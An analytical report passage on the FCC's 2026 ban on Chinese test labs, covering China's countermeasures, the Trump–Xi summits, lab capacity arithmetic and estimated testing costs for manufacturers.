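Reuters' description of the countries may also be imprecise. India and Switzerland are not foreign adversaries, so a rule based only on security risk could let their labs use the faster route until they lose their recognition in 2028. The FCC more likely kept the April definition of a Trusted Test Lab, under which those labs can't use the faster route. Otherwise it would be speeding up approvals for labs that it was about to exclude.

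The faster route is companies' main incentive to move early, but its value depends on the product. Ordinary earbuds rarely need pre-approval guidance, so a quicker review of that kind usually saves their maker no time, and the company may as well keep testing in Shenzhen until the autumn of 2028. A phone maker with a new antenna design could save weeks by switching now.

Private labs in China can work for the American market throughout this period, but the FCC can still withdraw recognition from any lab that breaks the existing rules, as it did with SGS-CSTC two weeks after the vote. A company that plans to stay with its Chinese lab until the period ends therefore has reason to find out who the lab's shareholders are.

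## Beijing's response and the Trump–Xi meeting

Three weeks after the vote, on 19 November 2026, President Trump met China's leader, Xi Jinping, in Shenzhen, where several of the labs the FCC has pursued are based. They talked for about an hour during the APEC summit. It was their third meeting of the year, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). Trump had gone to Beijing in May and Xi to Washington in September, and the two plan to meet again in December at the Group of 20 summit in Miami.

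Xi's trip to Washington was already over when the FCC voted. Trump received him at the White House on 24 September for a state visit with much ceremony, as ChinaTechNews.com's *Trump lays out the pomp for Xi* (2026) reported. The two leaders agreed to set up a channel for discussing AI safety, while talks on trade and military matters continued, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

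### The timing of the vote

The Star reported the vote under the headline that the ban came "ahead of Trump-Xi meeting". The dates are correct, but no public evidence shows that the FCC chose the day with the summit in mind. It announced the October vote 22 days in advance. In April it had also publicised its proposal 22 days before voting on it, so the interval looks routine.

Trump and Xi were also due to meet four times between May and December, so almost any FCC action in the second half of the year would have fallen "ahead of" a summit. The FCC voted on the April order weeks before Trump flew to Beijing, and banned Chinese robots eight weeks before Xi flew to Washington.

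Another possibility is that the FCC delayed the vote until Xi had gone home. The comment period closed on 14 July, and the FCC announced the vote 13 days after the state visit. But three months is not long for an agency to answer comments and write an order, and the FCC did not show similar tact over the robots.

The vote did not surprise Beijing. The day after the announcement, the state-run newspaper Global Times was already quoting Chinese analysts who opposed the plan (Ma, 2026, *US FCC plan to bar Chinese testing labs*).

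### The FCC's other measures against Chinese technology

The lab ban was one of a series. Martina and Alper (2026), in *US communications agency is the unlikely spearhead of Trump's China policy*, wrote for Reuters in August that an agency once better known for licensing television stations was leading some of the administration's most aggressive actions against China. The main ones are:

| Date | Products or services | What the FCC did |
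|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Drones | Banned imports of new Chinese models |
| By July 2026 | Consumer routers | Banned imports of new Chinese-made models |
| July 2026 | Components | Refused approval to devices with a "smart" component from a company on the Covered List |
| 28 July 2026 | Humanoid robots, four-legged robots and power inverters | Banned imports of new foreign-made models |
| 29 October 2026 | Test labs | Voted to end recognition by location from December 2028 |
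| November 2026 | Phone numbers | Proposed to restrict Chinese telecom operators' direct access to American numbers |

In the July decision on components, the FCC also told online marketplaces to show the FCC IDs of the certified devices they sell, as LexBlog noted. By August it was drafting a ban on new models of Chinese data centre components, Martina and Alper reported.

Reporters have tied the robot and inverter ban to competition over AI. Inverters, which convert direct current into alternating current, are a key part of the electricity supply for AI data centres, according to Axios' *Trump administration bans Chinese hardware with eye on AI race*. The administration argued that someone could take control of networked robots remotely or use them to spy on Americans. China makes roughly 85% of the world's humanoid robots, according to Chan (2026), in *U.S. bans foreign-made humanoid robots,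 targeting China over national security*, so a ban on all foreign models affects Chinese companies most.

The case against the robots was more specific than the one against the labs. In 2025, two researchers found an apparent back door that let anyone watch the owners of a robot dog made by the Chinese company Unitree. The FCC has not described a comparable discovery about a test lab.

The Trump administration determined that the robots and inverters were a security risk, and the FCC put them on its Covered List. The lab ban, by contrast, came out of the FCC's own rulemaking, which began under a Democratic chairwoman in 2024, and it needed a vote of the commissioners. The White House's role in the robot and inverter decision therefore doesn't show that it ordered the lab ban.

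### China's countermeasures of August 2026

China had retaliated against the FCC almost three months before the October vote. Two days after the robot ban of 28 July, the countries' chief trade negotiators spoke by video, and the next day the US Department of Homeland Security added 43 Chinese companies to its forced-labour list. On 5 August MOFCOM announced measures against both the FCC and Homeland Security. It listed testing labs among its grievances, along with drones, routers, submarine cables and telecom operations, according to Xinhua's *China rolls out countermeasures against U.S. restrictive measures* (2026).

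Two of the measures concerned testing and certification. MOFCOM put Compliance Testing LLC, a test lab in Mesa, Arizona, on its countermeasure list and barred everyone in China from doing business with it. In its order of 5 August, MOFCOM relied on China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law and accused the company of having "assisted and supported" the FCC, but did not say how.

The damage to the company depends on how many Chinese customers it had. Beijing's method may matter more than its choice of company, because it could list other American labs too. From December 2028, Chinese manufacturers that sell certified devices in the United States will have to hire labs outside China, and they are now forbidden to hire this one. Further listings could push that work to other reciprocal economies and frustrate Carr's hope of bringing testing back to the United States.

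The other measure concerned China Compulsory Certification (CCC), which 106 types of product need before sale in China. After certifying a product, Chinese certification bodies send inspectors back to the factory to check production. They had delegated some of these visits to American certification bodies, but China's accreditation regulator suspended the arrangement on 5 August. American factories that relied on those bodies' inspectors presumably have to wait for other inspectors.

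American bodies did have a minor role in China's approval system, but Beijing ended it. Carr can now point to that when he calls China non-reciprocal, although China was responding to American measures.

The rest of the package had less to do with labs:

- MOFCOM began reviewing exports of drones, drone parts and related technology to the United States case by case, and withdrew easier licensing for them.
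- It opened an investigation into imported office machines that print and copy, the first national security investigation China has held into foreign trade.
- It barred dealings with six American organisations, including Human Rights in China and the supply-chain company Altana Technologies, for supporting sanctions over Xinjiang.

The drone controls may hurt the most, since American companies hoping to replace the banned Chinese models may still need Chinese parts. The printer investigation is closest to the FCC's reasoning because, as in the FCC's rules, it matters who tested a product as well as who made it. The investigation covers machines with "foreign system software", which MOFCOM defines as drivers and embedded software that foreigners have developed, tested or maintained.

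*China retaliates against latest US restrictions with a range of swift countermeasures* (2026), published by the state-run Global Times, called the measures "decisive", while MOFCOM called them generally restrained. MOFCOM's description seems more accurate, because the package did not affect most trade and Xi still went to Washington seven weeks later. But MOFCOM also warned of further countermeasures if the United States introduced new restrictions.

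### MOFCOM's statement of 30 October

The October vote was a new restriction of that kind. MOFCOM responded the next day, demanding that the United States revoke the measures immediately and saying the FCC had ignored repeated Chinese protests. It defended Chinese labs as a cheap and efficient part of the world's testing system. It argued that forcing the work back to the United States would raise companies' costs, delay their products and ultimately hurt American consumers.

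MOFCOM said it remained open to talks and repeated its claim that Washington had rebuffed its proposals for an MRA. It also threatened "further necessary measures" if the United States persisted, without naming any or setting a deadline.

MOFCOM added that it had already taken countermeasures in response to earlier restrictions, according to Global Times' *China urges US to immediately revoke FCC restrictions on Chinese testing labs* (2026). It did not list them, but it almost certainly meant the 5 August package, which was directed at the FCC by name and hit an American test lab. If so, China did not retaliate again for the October vote, but cited its August measures and repeated the warning it had given then.

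The most serious charge was that the FCC had violated the "important consensus" between the two heads of state. MOFCOM used the same phrase in August and late November, but it did not explain in any of these statements what the leaders had agreed. The phrase has two likely meanings.

In August MOFCOM counted the FCC's offences since the October 2025 meeting in Busan, South Korea, where Trump and Xi agreed to a truce in their trade war, so the truce is the most natural candidate. The other candidate is the broader understanding that Chinese officials call a "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability". MOFCOM used this expression in August, and Xi repeated it in Shenzhen. He said the relationship rested on "respect, fairness and reciprocity". Reciprocity is also the FCC's stated reason for excluding Chinese labs.

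Neither is known to include a promise about test labs. Ng lists what the earlier meetings of 2026 produced: new bodies to discuss trade and investment, a US$30 billion framework for reducing tariffs, better communication on AI risks, and an extension of the truce to 10 January 2027. The accusation is justified only if the leaders also agreed to stop introducing restrictions of any kind, and MOFCOM has not cited any text that says so.

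The FCC was already removing state-owned Chinese labs before the Busan meeting, but it proposed to exclude private ones only afterwards. MOFCOM can therefore fairly complain that the policy became much tougher during the truce.

### The meeting in Shenzhen

American agencies kept acting against Chinese labs as the summit approached. On 13 November, officials from the two countries held the first meeting of the new trade body by video. They discussed tariffs and how to carry out earlier agreements, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of trade council* (2026). On the same date, the FCC withdrew its recognition of SGS-CSTC, a lab in the summit's host city. There is no sign that the two events were connected, and the FCC had started the case months earlier.

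Three days later the US Commerce Department announced new licence requirements for advanced chips. They covered exports to five countries from which the chips might reach China, including Singapore and Malaysia. They also covered sales of large amounts of remote computing power to Chinese companies. ChinaTechNews.com's *China-US tech tensions flare ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (2026) reported that Beijing condemned the rules within a day and again promised countermeasures. By then the lab ban was one of the smaller technology disputes between the two governments.

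The official Chinese account of the meeting, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not mention labs or the FCC. It covers drugs, illegal immigrants, online fraud, AI safety and Taiwan. On trade, Xi asked only that the two sides communicate more and "address each other's concerns". Ng reports that Trump's opening remarks dealt with Iran, energy shipments and Chinese purchases from American farmers.

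Neither leader is known to have raised the labs, though official summaries leave things out, and someone may have raised them in the room or at a lower level. George Chen of The Asia Group, a Washington consultancy, offered Ng a plausible explanation for the choice of subjects. Agricultural trade is easier to advance than AI and chip exports, he said, and both sides may want quick results that build trust. The lab ban would be hard to undo quickly, because the FCC would have to reverse a unanimous vote or the two governments would have to negotiate an agreement on testing.

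The meeting ended warmly. Scripps News' *Trump, Xi and Putin announce agreements after historic meeting in China* (2026) reported that Putin also took part, and that the leaders reached agreements on energy and nuclear risks but remained divided over trade. According to the Chinese account, Trump and Xi also agreed to draw up an action plan for US–China relations.

Three days later, on 22 November, MOFCOM complained about the FCC again. It was responding to the proposal on phone numbers, but a spokesperson also accused the agency of still trying to cut supply chains in "testing and certification", according to Xinhua's *China urges U.S. to revoke proposed telecom restrictions* (2026). MOFCOM called on the United States to rescind the measures and return to consultations.

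That complaint is the best evidence that Trump did not agree to drop the lab ban in Shenzhen, since MOFCOM would hardly have kept objecting in public if he had. As of early December 2026, the truce was still in force, the FCC was not known to have changed or delayed the order, and China was not known to have retaliated against it specifically. The truce expires almost two years before the labs lose their recognition, so Beijing has little reason to hurry.

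### Why the FCC kept acting during the talks

The FCC kept adding restrictions while Trump was courting Xi, even though Trump had chosen Carr to lead the agency. Commentators disagree about whether its actions contradicted the president's diplomacy.

Martina and Alper treat the FCC as part of Trump's China policy. They call Carr a Trump ally and describe his measures as an effort to remove what Washington sees as risks in American supply chains. By this account, Trump can be friendly to Xi while his officials reduce US dependence on China. The robot ban fits this account well because the administration itself supplied the security finding. The evidence is weaker for the lab ban, but Carr cited the president's trade policy, and Trump is not known to have objected.

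In *Can Trump sustain his detente with China?*, published in the South China Morning Post in June, Seth (2026) wrote that Trump's thaw faced resistance from Congress and his own administration. If that applies to the FCC, the agency was pursuing a harder line than the president wanted. CBS News' *Trump and Xi are set to meet in China* (2026) also reported divisions in Trump's cabinet before the Shenzhen meeting, but these were over American chips reaching China. Nobody has produced evidence that officials also disagreed about test labs. Commissioners from both parties voted for the ban, so it is a poor example of a few hardliners defying the president.

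MOFCOM accuses the FCC of abusing its powers and stretching the idea of national security, contrary to what the two presidents agreed. Blaming the agency may reflect a sincere view of how Washington works, but it also lets Beijing attack the policy without attacking Trump, and lets him overrule the FCC without admitting that he broke a promise.

Other Chinese commentators see American behaviour as consistent. The analysts whom Chi interviewed for Global Times called the vote a further expansion of technology restrictions. In *專家：美國對華新限制措施既傷害自己又殃及無辜* (2026), Liu Zhiqin, a senior researcher at Renmin University's Chongyang Institute for Financial Studies, told the Russian state news agency Sputnik that the new restrictions continued American hegemony and unilateralism and were therefore no surprise. He also predicted, apparently correctly, that they would not materially affect the coming summit.

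Liu was less convincing when he said that losing American work would make no fundamental difference to Chinese labs. That is hard to believe of a lab that does as much American work as Shenzhen STS, and it fits poorly with MOFCOM's complaint that the FCC has seriously harmed Chinese interests.

Samm Sacks of the American think tank New America was more worried about the diplomacy. She told Chan in July that the restrictions were "a steady drumbeat of potential flashpoints" before the September summit. China retaliated, but the state visit went ahead. After that, neither government had much reason to think that a vote on test labs would wreck the next meeting.

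The best explanation for the timing of the lab ban may be that the FCC was following its normal procedure. It had been tightening its rules on labs step by step since 2024, and that process would have produced much the same dates even if Trump and Xi had never met.

The long delay before the ban takes effect would also be consistent with using the ban as a bargaining chip. The United States could offer to recognise Chinese labs again in return for an agreement on testing, which China says it wants to negotiate. Neither government has publicly offered such a trade, but there is still time for one, since the ban starts only seven weeks before Trump is due to leave office.

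## Moving the testing before December 2028

Labs in China tested 82% of the devices approved in 2025. If the number of devices stays the same, the labs that tested the other 18% will have to do about 5.6 times as much work for the American market from December 2028. American labs would need to do about 25 times as much to test every device themselves, going by the 4% share Carr gave in *FCC bans Chinese labs from testing US electronics*.

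The multiple is a little higher if labs in India, Thailand and other non-reciprocal economies are excluded too. Labs in the United States and MRA countries tested 16.1% of devices in 2024, according to figures the FCC cited in April. If they take over all the testing, their FCC work will grow to about 6.2 times its 2024 level. They would have to more than double it each year to reach that level in the 25 months between the vote and the cut-off.

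FCC work is only part of most labs' business, so their total capacity doesn't have to grow as much as their FCC work. A German lab, for example, also tests products for Europe and might spend a fifth of its time on American approvals. If that fifth grows 6.2 times and the rest stays the same, the lab needs to become about twice as big.

Testing time also varies by device, and a phone that uses dozens of frequency bands takes much longer than a Bluetooth mouse. Labs in reciprocal economies handle a larger share of the applications that need pre-approval guidance than of all certifications, so the devices they test probably take longer on average. If each takes twice as long as a device tested in China, the multiple falls to 3.6.

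| Labs that take over the work | Growth needed |
|---|---|
| All labs outside China | 5.6 times their present FCC work |
| Labs in the United States and MRA countries | 6.2 times |
| American labs alone | 25 times |
| Labs in the United States and MRA countries, if their present devices take twice as long to test (assumed) | 3.6 times |
| The same labs, if FCC work also fills only a fifth of their time (assumed) | 1.5 times their total work |

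Spare capacity would lower all these figures. A lab that runs one shift a day could add a second without building anything, if it could find the engineers. The FCC's April order does not say how busy the remaining labs are.

*Not a Ban—a Squeeze* (Zhou, 2026), an essay in the newsletter China Tech Bite, reports figures that FCC officials presented the day before the vote. Labs in China were involved in about 13% of applications in 2007, and their share took 18 years to reach 82.3%. The FCC is allowing about two years to reverse that increase.

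### Chambers, engineers and accreditors

A lab that wants to expand needs shielded chambers, measuring equipment and engineers who know the American rules. A new site also needs accreditation and then FCC recognition. The April order has no estimate of what a chamber costs or how long any of these steps takes. The best guide to staff costs is the FCC's figure of $120 an hour for an American engineer.

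The paperwork for a new lab depends on where it is. In a country that has a mutual recognition agreement (MRA) with the US, a government-approved authority vouches for the lab to the FCC. In April the FCC recognised 24 accreditation bodies in 23 such countries. Taiwan, Japan and Germany are MRA countries, so they already have a system for getting labs recognised.

Countries that qualify only through a new trade agreement may not have recognised labs ready by December 2028. Two of the three American bodies that accredit labs in countries without a mutual recognition agreement had FCC approval to work in Indonesia, but none had it for Bangladesh or Cambodia. An accreditor would have to get FCC approval for Cambodia before anyone could open a recognised lab there. Malaysia was not on the accreditors' lists either, so a lab there would need to use the APEC agreement or wait for an accreditor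 to get approval for Malaysia.

The Philippines looks like a poor choice. The FCC lets American accreditors work there under the rules for non-MRA countries, and CAICT lists it among the places the ban would affect.

The certification bodies (TCBs) should be less of a bottleneck, although TIA (2025) warned of limited capacity at both labs and TCBs. All the TCBs are already in the United States or MRA countries. They review the reports from Shenzhen today and can review the same number from Taipei in 2029.

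FCC staffing may be a tighter constraint for new technologies. Labs in reciprocal economies have their own faster queue for pre-approval guidance, but after the cut-off every application will come from such a lab, so the queue will no longer give them priority over other applicants. The shorter list of devices that need the review will still help.

### The cost of testing a pair of earbuds

FCC testing costs $400 to $1,300 in China and $3,000 to $4,000 in the United States, according to CE Pro, which took the figures from Tom's Hardware. CE Pro adds that testing also costs more in Taiwan and Europe than in China, but gives no prices. It doesn't say what kind of product the ranges cover, and a complicated phone surely costs more to test than a simple Bluetooth device.

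These prices allow an estimate of the cost of testing earbuds made in Shenzhen. In this example, the earbuds fail their first test because an antenna emits too much energy outside its band. Engineers redesign the antenna, and the lab tests the new version.

| Input | Shenzhen | United States | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| First test | $850 | $3,500 | Middle of CE Pro's ranges |
| Retest | $425 | $1,750 | Assumed: half price |
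| Shipping, each round | $20 | $200 | Assumed |
| Staff time to arrange each round | 4 hours | 8 hours | Assumed |
| Redesign | 40 hours | 40 hours | Assumed |
| Engineer's hour | $120 | $120 | FCC figure for American engineers |
| **Total with one failure** | **$7,075** | **$12,370** | |
| **Total if the first test succeeds** | **$1,350** | **$4,660** | |

Moving the tests adds about $5,300 if the earbuds fail once and $3,300 if they don't fail. These figures use the middle of CE Pro's price ranges. At the extremes, the extra cost with one failure is about $3,900 to $6,700. The redesign costs the same in both places, so it doesn't affect the difference. A Shenzhen engineer probably costs much less than $120 an hour, which would lower both totals.

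Testing in Taiwan would probably cost less than testing in the United States. If a test there cost $2,000 and shipping $100 a round, both of which are guesses, the total with one failure would be $9,920.

The company could also test informally in Shenzhen, fix the antenna there and send only the finished design abroad. If the informal tests cost as much as official ones do now, the American test adds $4,660 to the Shenzhen bill, for a total of $11,735. That is slightly cheaper than doing everything in America, and the saving grows if the earbuds fail more than once. If the earbuds would have passed the first time, the money spent on informal testing is wasted.

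Time may matter more than the added testing bill. If a test takes a week, and shipping and customs add another week for each round abroad, earbuds that fail once would take two weeks to test in Shenzhen and four in the United States. If the company loses $10,000 of profit for each week of delay, the two extra weeks cost it $20,000, nearly four times the added testing bill.

All this assumes that the American lab can start immediately. If the company has to wait six weeks for a place in the schedule, and then another six for the retest, it could miss the Christmas season. A long queue would do more damage than the higher price and is the hardest part to predict.

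### Small manufacturers pay more per product

An extra $5,300 adds about half a cent per pair to an earbud model that sells a million pairs, but $5.30 per pair to one that sells 1,000, which is a lot for a cheap product. Many small Shenzhen companies launch new models often and sell few of each. A company that launches 30 models a year, each of which fails testing once, would pay nearly $160,000 more.

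Zhou also argues, without numbers, that companies with many models, frequent updates and low sales per model will find it hardest to adjust. Such companies will probably launch fewer models for the American market. If enough of them do, the remaining labs will have less to test than the simple arithmetic implies.

Ready-made radio modules with their own certification could help some of them, but CTA told the FCC in June 2026 that moving the tests would make the modules more expensive and might mean more testing of the finished products. The price increase is probably small, because a module maker can spread the cost of one test over a very large number of modules. The extra product testing could matter more, but that depends on how the FCC treats modules that need retesting.

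In August 2025, TIA reported a lower figure from one of its members, whose internal analysis found that its testing costs would rise by 30% if all Chinese labs lost their recognition. This is hard to compare with CE Pro's prices, which imply that an American test costs about four times as much as a Chinese one. The member may already do most of its testing outside China, or it may expect to use somewhere cheaper than the United States. TIA did not name the company, which had a reason to emphasise the cost because TIA was using the figure to argue against wider restrictions.

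### Forecasts of delays, and who makes them

American industry and Chinese officials have made similar predictions. In a May 2025 letter, CTA and the telecommunications trade group INCOMPAS told the FCC that approvals could slow down if many labs lost their recognition at once (CTA and INCOMPAS, 2025). TIA expected backlogs to affect even members that did not test in China, because they would be competing for the same labs as everyone else. This is plausible, since a company that has used a lab in Texas for years may have to share it with many new customers in 2028.

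On the day of the vote, the Chinese news site Guancha reported that the National Electrical Manufacturers Association doubted the benefits could outweigh what it saw as large and foreseeable harm. The association was especially worried about too little notice, and the FCC has since allowed 25 months. These groups represent companies that pay for tests, so they benefit from keeping tests cheap.

The testing industry's trade body, TIC Council Americas, asked the FCC to give its recent reforms time to work before doing anything more disruptive. It predicted backlogs, higher costs and slower certification if manufacturers all had to look for new labs at the same time. Testing companies outside China should gain customers, but some of the largest testing groups also have labs in China, so they stand to lose business too.

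Element, an international testing company, said in July that replacing China's capacity "will not happen overnight", as Chi reported. It expected the worst shortages in specialised tests, which few labs can do. Element has an interest in persuading customers to book early, but its point about specialised tests is sound, because a country with plenty of ordinary chambers may have only one or two labs that can do a rare measurement.

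MOFCOM said the ban would raise costs and delay products. The Global Times report on its statement adds that FCC measures had already disrupted supply chains. Zhou Mi, a researcher at a MOFCOM think tank, told Chi that companies around the world would bear the cost of adjusting. Both MOFCOM and Zhou were defending an industry that will lose work, and neither gave a figure.

In *FCC Bans All Chinese Testing Labs From US Electronics Certification*, Barrientos warned in the spring that phones due in the autumn might be delayed until winter. His article mentions the comment period but not the FCC's plan for a two-year transition. Companies can still use Chinese labs to test phones launching in the autumn of 2028. Products planned for sale in the first half of 2029 are most at risk of delay.

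Delays in early 2029 seem likely for some products, but large price rises seem unlikely for anything that sells in quantity. The earbuds estimate supports this view of price rises, though it assumes today's testing prices. American and Taiwanese labs can charge more if demand for them greatly exceeds supply.

### How much testing will return to the United States?

Carr hopes the policy will bring testing back to the United States, and American labs will almost certainly get more work. But the rule gives them no advantage over labs in Taiwan, which are closer to the factories.

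If American labs keep their 2024 share of the work done in the United States and MRA countries, they will test about 22% of all devices, up from 3.6%. That would be a success for Carr, but more than three-quarters of the testing would still take place abroad.

The figures from 2007 also suggest that other countries have more to regain than the United States. Zhou puts the American share that year at 31%. China had 13%, which left 56% for the rest of the world. By 2025 that 56% had fallen to about 14%, so labs in other countries lost more of the market to China than American labs did.

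These shares are weak evidence of how many empty chambers American labs have. If the number of approvals has grown by a factor of more than 8.6 since 2007, American labs now test more devices than they did then, despite their smaller share.

### Few firm plans so far

The most confident promise to expand American testing capacity comes from Compliance Testing, the Arizona lab that campaigned for the ban and that Beijing put on its countermeasure list in August. Its chief executive, Michael Schafer, says that American labs "stand ready to rapidly scale capacity", but he does not say how many chambers or engineers they would add, or when.

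The company's campaign page also gives two sizes for the market, $1.5 billion and $28 billion a year. The higher figure can't be right, because at $4,000 a test it would pay for seven million tests a year, or more than 11,000 for each of the 603 labs that the FCC recognised in April. The page also refers to a US–China MRA, which does not exist. Compliance Testing has an obvious interest in the ban, although Beijing's sanctions keep it from taking on Chinese customers.

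Other testing companies sounded less ready. The FCC's summary of comments from Sporton, Nemko and Washington Laboratories includes a suggestion of grants or tax incentives to help small and medium-sized American labs with their costs. The FCC responded with faster reviews, which bring in customers but don't cover the cost of a test chamber.

Western testing groups should find it easier to adapt. Barrientos counts 27 Chinese subsidiaries of companies such as Intertek, SGS and TÜV Rheinland that the ban would affect. These groups can keep their customers in Shenzhen and send the samples to their labs elsewhere. But Barrientos reports no such plans, and Element's public statements are about the risks for manufacturers rather than new labs of its own.

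Some groups may be waiting to see how the FCC applies its rules. According to Guancha, the American Council of Independent Laboratories warned that a broad reading of them could affect a company that has an office or lab in a non-reciprocal economy, even if that operation has nothing to do with FCC testing. A Western group might then have to choose between its FCC work and its Chinese business. The FCC is unlikely to want this, since a broad reading would remove many of the labs meant to replace the Chinese ones.

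### Will Chinese labs move abroad?

In *Not a Ban—a Squeeze*, Zhou argues that the FCC is using access to the American market to push part of China's electronics industry offshore. Large Chinese testing groups can afford to open labs abroad, while small ones with local customers can't. Official tests would move first, and equipment, technicians and supporting services might follow.

The claim about official tests is correct almost by definition, because nobody will be able to do them in China. Zhou's other claim, that Chinese companies will open labs abroad, is still a prediction, and Zhou names no company that has announced a move. Moving would make commercial sense, because a Chinese group with a lab in Malaysia could find the faults in Shenzhen, do the official test near Penang and send the customer one bill.

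The main obstacle is that the FCC might also exclude labs abroad that have a Chinese parent company. A group with a Chinese state shareholder above the 10% limit can't use this route.

Zhou's broader claim, that the rule could gradually weaken China's advantages in manufacturing, looks doubtful on cost alone. An additional $5,300 per model is a poor reason to leave a city where the factory, engineers and suppliers are close together. Companies can also keep doing informal tests there. US tariffs have been a stronger reason to move, and CE Pro notes that many manufacturers began looking for other locations in April 2025. A company that has already moved its factory to Mexico no longer has the convenience of a nearby lab in Shenzhen.

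The essay also misdescribes the tests when it says that American agencies will have to check robot vacuums for spyware. The official tests measure radio emissions, wherever the lab is.

### The risk of building too early

Manufacturers have good reasons to keep testing in China until late 2028, because it is cheaper and closer. Zhou reports that the order includes transition arrangements for applications already received by the cut-off. If so, companies will probably hurry to apply for their 2029 products in the autumn of 2028. Labs in China would be very busy then, and labs elsewhere might be quiet for the first weeks of 2029.

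Anyone building a lab in Texas or Taiwan has to pay for chambers and train engineers before most of the customers arrive. Those customers may never come if Washington and Beijing agree on an MRA or the next administration reverses the ban. But if labs wait until the demand is certain, they will be too late to prevent a shortage.

Manufacturers could reduce the risk by signing contracts now for tests in 2029, which would give labs a reason to expand. Large companies can do this more easily than a small earbud maker that doesn't yet know what it will be selling. Staying in China until the deadline is also risky. Carr said around the time of the vote that the FCC suspected four Chinese labs of reusing results for different products, according to Zhou. A company that uses one of them may have to find a new lab well before December 2028.
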